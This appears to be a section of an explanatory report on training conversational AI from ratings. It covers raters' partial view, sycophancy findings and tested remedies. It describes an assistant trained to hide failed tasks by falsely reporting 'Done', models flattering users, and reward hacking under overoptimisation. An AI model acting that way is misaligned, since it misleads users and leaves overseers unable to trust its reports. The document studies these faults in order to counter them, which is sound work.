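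Judges that answered without reasoning were less accurate on the human stories, but led to better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. This may be partly because the larger judge used as the reference also answered without reasoning and could share some of their quirks. A limited check with a different judge was inconclusive. Still, the fall from 803 to 501 shows that a reward can be accurate on recorded material but unsafe to optimise.

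### What a reader of the transcript misses

Someone reading a conversation may not know what the user privately wanted. A person who shares a poem may want encouragement, or may be about to send it to a publisher. The reader also doesn't know what happened next, for instance whether advice to confront a manager led to the user losing a job. The transcript also leaves out whatever the system did in the background.

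*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when a system learns from raters with an incomplete view. The raters judge each conversation by what they believe probably happened. Training then favours the policy that looks best to them, which may not be the best policy.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to cancel a subscription, and the attempt works half the time. A successful cancellation is worth 10 to the user. An admitted failure is worth 0, because the user can try another way, and a hidden failure is worth −5, because the user keeps paying. The rater sees only the messages. When the assistant writes "Done", she thinks the message is 80 per cent likely to be true, so she values it at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7.

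| Policy | Average value as the rater sees it | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Admits failures | 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.5 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 |
| Always writes "Done" | 7 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−5) = 2.5 |

Training on the rater's judgements produces an assistant that hides its failures, although that policy is worth half as much to the user as admitting them. Moderate suspicion doesn't solve the problem, because admitting failure would score higher only if the rater disbelieved "Done" more than two-thirds of the time. If she knew which policy she was rating, her average ratings would match the user's, but raters seldom know that.

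Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for cases like this, where a policy looks better because it makes the rater overestimate it more. In the example, she overestimates each hidden failure by 12 points, which averages to 6 points over all conversations, compared with 0 for the policy that admits failures. The definition concerns the rater's false beliefs and doesn't require any intent from the system.

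The opposite fault is overjustification, where a system performs worse in order to keep the rater from underestimating its performance. Lang's group compares this to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to discuss the next step. A listening agent might keep typing "I hear you" to show a reader that it is paying attention, even though the messages interrupt the speaker's story.

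Their theorem compares a policy that is best for the user with one that looks best to the rater, where neither policy is best by both standards. If what happened fully determines what the rater sees, the second policy must show at least one of these two faults relative to the first. This holds even with unlimited ratings, because more ratings only measure the rater's mistaken beliefs more exactly.

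The rater's partial view is a different problem from the system's partial view in a POMDP. In a POMDP, the system cannot see the user's state, and the reward function is given. In Lang's model, the system sees everything, but the person supplying the reward does not. Real conversations usually have both problems. Giving the system a better belief state helps it deal with the user's hidden state but can make the rater's partial view a worse problem, because a system that can tell when a failure will go unnoticed has more chances to benefit from hiding it.

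### Training on users' own approval

Collecting ratings from the user instead of an outsider solves only part of this problem. Users know their own aims and mood, but they may also believe a system that wrongly says "Done", and they may enjoy hearing that they were right.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term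 feedback".

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations had looked good and the small group of users who tried the update had liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called that the wrong decision.

The testers' doubts are some evidence that outsiders can notice problems that users' ratings don't show. But the testers hadn't specifically flagged sycophancy, and the standard evaluations, which were also a kind of outside judgement, didn't detect it either. The effect of the thumbs ratings alone is also uncertain, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

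*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) compared 11 language models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in one of four such Reddit disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy in points on a seven-point scale:

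| Effect of the sycophantic reply | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic replies more and were more likely to want to use the same source again. Telling them that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but did not significantly reduce its effect on their judgement.

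Participants in the first two experiments were outsiders who imagined being in someone else's place, much as NTT's rater did, and they too preferred the flattering replies. If anything, their preference was stronger than that of people discussing their own conflicts, although reading one reply is different from holding a conversation. An outside rater therefore doesn't automatically correct for flattery. Members of the Reddit community disagreed with the flattering replies because they were answering a different question, which was who had behaved badly.

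The experiments have some limits. They compared endorsement with disapproval, so some of the difference in ratings may reflect a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for flattery. The real conflicts in the third experiment had no community verdict, so some of those participants may have been right. The main results on repairing relationships concern what people said they would do. However, in letters to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had read non-sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read sycophantic ones.

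In a May 2026 follow-up, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 participants talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

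Cheng and colleagues argue that market forces alone are unlikely to fix sycophancy, because it attracts users. However, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured flattery and agreement across models from several developers and found no substantial trend towards more of either over time.

### Whose satisfaction should count

One argument for using outsiders' ratings is that they can correct for flattery. A user in a quarrel wants to be right and often hears only one side. An outsider has no pride at stake and can consider the person who isn't in the conversation. Cheng's group found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention that other person. Users may not notice the omission, so training on their ratings is unlikely to correct it.

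The opposing view is that outside raters override what users want. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* argues that expert raters apply guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may differ from users'. In a chat about pets, there may be no error to correct, and a low score may only mean that the rater would have preferred a different conversation.

Cultural differences strengthen this objection. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their Reddit baseline may reflect the norms of a particular population and that their participants' judgements probably reflect American norms. A reply that one group considers flattery could be ordinary courtesy in another. In a published response to a letter in *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, they add that people use AI in different roles, such as adviser, editor and assistant, and that each calls for a different amount of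 agreement. They conclude that any single human baseline is an imperfect comparison.

Users are divided about sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who used ChatGPT's validation as emotional support and said it helped them. Others found its feedback meaningless once they realised it would validate any position, and some lost confidence in their own work.

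Defenders of third-party ratings can reasonably answer the charge that raters impose their own taste by asking them to apply the user's standard with better information, rather than say what they would have liked themselves. If a system replies "Done" to a request to cancel a subscription, a rater who knows the subscription is still active can mark the reply down without having any view on how the user should live.

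Defenders of the user's judgement can reply that it is legitimate to want comfort. Someone who asks to be listened to hasn't asked for a verdict. People chose the sycophantic AI largely because they felt understood, and NTT's listening agent was meant to give users that feeling. If the concern is that users rate too soon, a designer can ask them again later instead of having someone else rate the conversation.

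These replies bring the two sides closer, since both give weight to what the user would think when better informed. They still disagree about a user who stays convinced by flattery. That user's later rating will also be high, but the flattery may hurt a friend who never gets an apology. Satisfaction scores cannot settle this disagreement, because the friend doesn't give one. The argument for outside judgement is therefore stronger when a conversation affects other people or has an outcome that someone can check, and weaker when the user only wants company.

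### Remedies that researchers have tested

Delayed feedback has the clearest results. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping assistant on the preferences of a language model that played the customer. The simulated customer judged one version's conversations immediately, and the other's only after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the television it had bought really had 8K resolution. Because that outcome didn't depend on how the assistant had described the product, raising false hopes couldn't improve it.

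The researchers then tested the assistants on 200 people recruited online, who had to find products that met set requirements:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

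The two assistants received similar immediate ratings. Once people learned what they had bought, their ratings of the first assistant fell by more than a point. The value of the decision is the most convincing measure because it was based on the products' features and prices rather than anyone's opinion. An unsuitable purchase counted as −1 and buying nothing as 0.

The method needs an outcome that someone can observe or plausibly simulate. An observer can check whether a television has 8K resolution, but the effect of a good listener might be that the speaker sleeps better or calls a friend. A developer could ask speakers the next day whether the chat had helped, though this would lose the convenience that made third-party ratings attractive. Liang's experiments covered only shopping, restaurants and course advice.

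Combining users' and outsiders' scores has had mixed results. Meta's researchers gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward and 0.3 to a safety reward, both based on expert raters' judgements, and varied the weight on predicted hearts. A hearts weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 per cent with little loss of helpfulness. A hearts weight of 0.3 produced the 28 per cent gain but reduced helpfulness more. Safety scores fell by a similar amount at both weights. The outsiders' rewards evidently limited these losses without preventing them, and the designers still had to decide how much helpfulness to give up for more hearts.

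Using several raters averages out random disagreement, but not biases they share, such as a weakness for flattery. Raters from different cultures might share fewer biases. Most of the evidence on using multiple raters comes from ensembles of reward models rather than panels of people. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation, though the title of one includes the qualification that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

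Another approach is to model what the rater could see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations of an assistant installing software. Standard training never produced the best policy, while training that accounted for the rater's limited view produced it in three of the four. They attributed one of those successes to luck, because the ratings didn't contain enough information to identify the right policy. The method also requires knowing what the rater believes after every possible observation, which is realistic only in very simple settings.

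Developers can also collect new ratings as the policy changes, so that the reward model learns from the system's latest behaviour. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Gao and colleagues found that penalising a policy for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping sooner, with no measurable improvement in the gold score at a given distance. But the reward keeps rising after quality has peaked, so a developer needs a separate measure to know when to stop. Raychev's group could see the peak at 803 because they had a second judge scoring the policy throughout. For a listening agent, the obvious second measure is ratings from new users, but the outside rater was supposed to make those ratings unnecessary.
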